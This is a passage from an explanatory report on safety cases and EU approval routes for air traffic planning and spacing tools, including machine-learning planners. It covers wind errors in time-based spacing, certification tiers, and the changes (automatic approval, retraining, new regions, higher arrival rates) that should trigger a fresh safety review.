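Tools already familiar in approach control have less authority than Hawk, but their errors can still be hard for a controller to see. For example, with EUROCONTROL's figures, a spacing tool that uses time instead of distance would shorten a 5-mile gap to about 4.3 miles in a strong headwind, so that the gap still took 122 seconds to fly. If the wind were actually light, the aircraft would cover 4.3 miles in about 106 seconds. The follower would then be 16 seconds too close, even though the controller would see it exactly on its marker.

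A safety case for the tool has to show that the wind data are current, that the tool adds enough buffer for errors, and that it returns to a fixed distance when the wind data fail. A controller's check of the screen can't replace this evidence, because the controller is spacing aircraft by the displayed distance, which may be wrong.

Public documents contain parts of such a case. The time-based separation example in EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* applies the guidance only in part. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Step 1 Final SPR* (2015) sets out safety and performance requirements for an arrival manager that serves several airports. Such requirements specify what the tool must achieve, but a safety case for a system in service would also have to show that a particular installation meets them with its own runways, staff and equipment.

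### How EU rules divide the approvals

European law already treats planning and control equipment differently. Regulation 2023/1768 sets three approval routes for air traffic equipment, and the European Commission said the need for the stricter routes should depend partly on how critical the equipment is to safety. In the strictest route, EASA certifies the equipment. In the middle route, an approved manufacturer or designer declares that it complies. In the least strict, the air traffic service provider can issue a statement of compliance itself, according to the text of the regulation published by Lexaris.

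EASA's *AMC & GM to the Articles of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1768* (2023) assigns a route to each function:

| Function | Approval route |
|---|---|
| Equipment that helps controllers separate aircraft or prevent collisions; controller–pilot communication | Certification by EASA |
| Navigation; surveillance; communication between ground stations | Declaration by an approved company |
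| Flow management; airspace management; weather; aeronautical information; other air traffic services | Statement of compliance |

The delay adviser would need only a statement of compliance, because it supports flow management. The same would apply to the schedule adviser if a flow management unit used it, but a version bought by an airline for its own planning would probably fall outside these rules. The automatic controller would need certification, because it would separate aircraft.

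The approval route for an arrival manager is less clear. EASA's *Detailed Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance & Guidance Material* (2023) puts extended arrival managers, which start organising the queue far from the airport, under the statement of compliance. But in *Air Traffic Management / Air Navigation Services (ATM/ANS) ground equipment*, a set of answers to industry questions, EASA says that the route depends on the equipment's purpose, and that equipment with several functions follows the route for the most critical one. EASA also counts electronic flight strips, the on-screen records that controllers keep for each flight, as support for separation. An arrival manager that fed its landing order into those strips might therefore need certification, and a spacing marker that controllers use to keep two aircraft apart would almost certainly need it.

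The approval route barely addresses the quality of a planner's forecasts. EASA's specific standards for flow systems mostly concern data exchange, such as the format of flight plans and messages, and its standards for extended arrival managers are similar. The general requirements are more relevant to safety. Under them, software assurance must match the safety assessment, and serious failures must be unlikely. A provider could therefore follow the correct route and still have to produce nearly all the evidence about forecast errors through its own assessment.

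Dividing systems by function is practical, but it doesn't always match the harm that a fault could do. One questioner asked EASA about a tower weather system that could give controllers the wrong air pressure, and mentioned that a wrong pressure value had nearly caused an accident in Paris. EASA replied that weather systems typically need only a statement of compliance. Like a weather system, a flow planner can contribute to an accident without ever separating aircraft.

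These rules are also still coming into force. Until 13 September 2028, providers may use a statement of compliance even for equipment that will later need certification, so a spacing tool installed in 2026 might not yet have an EASA certificate. In 2024, EASA said it had no plans for a public register of these statements.

### Changes that should reopen the case

A planner's safety case can become out of date even if nobody rewrites the software. EU rules partly address this by separating major changes to equipment from minor ones. According to EASA, a change is major if it introduces a new way of operating, new technology, new or modified software functions, different hardware or a different system architecture. For a major change, the provider must issue a new statement of compliance. For a minor one, the provider records what it did and why the equipment still complies.

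A facility should reopen the safety case before it lets recommendations take effect automatically, even if the change is only a new setting. Suppose it decides that a reroute will go ahead unless someone objects within three minutes. The planner makes the same recommendations as before, but a busy manager's silence now counts as approval. Earlier evidence about how many errors reviewers catch would no longer apply, and the facility would have to test how often they object to bad reroutes in time.

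The planning horizon can also shorten unnoticed. If the delay adviser keeps revising its plan as flights approach, it may start advising on aircraft that are already in the air. Staff can't hold those flights at the gate, so the original argument that staff have time to correct mistakes doesn't cover them. The simplest control is a cut-off after which the adviser stops making suggestions. Moving the cut-off from two hours to 30 minutes before arrival should require new simulations with the controllers who will receive the traffic.

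Sending advice directly to controllers' displays would change who uses it and which equipment it can affect. A number that used to go to a local manager, who had time to question it, would go straight to a controller who is separating aircraft. A software fault might also slow or corrupt the display. If the FAA made such a connection, its argument that SMART is separate from controllers' systems would no longer fully hold. Under the EU's rules, the same step could move a planning tool towards certification.

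Retraining is more awkward, because a planner that never learns from new schedules will become less accurate. Supporting the earlier target of no more than one serious overstatement in 250 evenings would take about 750 evenings without an error. If the developer retrained the model every three months, no version would be in service for more than about 90 evenings. Most of the evidence for each version would therefore have to come from replaying the same difficult evenings, including storms never used in training. The safety case could allow routine retraining in advance, provided the new version passes fixed tests in every weather category. A model with new inputs or a different structure should go through a fuller review. EU rules might not treat every retraining as a major change, since the planner's function and architecture may stay the same.

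When the system moves to a new region, the software stays the same but the runways, weather and working habits differ. Evidence that the code runs correctly should still apply, but evidence about forecast errors may not. The assumption that controllers have somewhere to hold aircraft may also fail, as it largely did at Reagan National. The risk needs to be recalculated for the larger number of flights.

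Managers may permit more traffic because the planner works well, and this is the easiest change to miss. Suppose they raise LaGuardia's normal rate from 36 landings an hour to 38 because forecasts have improved. If unexpected fog then cuts the rate to 28 and the Command Center stops departures at once, flights already on their way keep arriving for an hour and fifty minutes. At the end of that time, about 18 aircraft would be waiting, compared with 15 at the old rate.

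The higher rate also weakens the fallback. Before the increase, staff who lost the planner could return to the old forecast and handle their usual traffic, but now they would have to handle more flights with that same forecast. The software has not changed, and the manager who raised the rate may never have read its safety case. The safety case should therefore include the assumed traffic level, and whoever sets the arrival rate should have to check that level before raising the rate.
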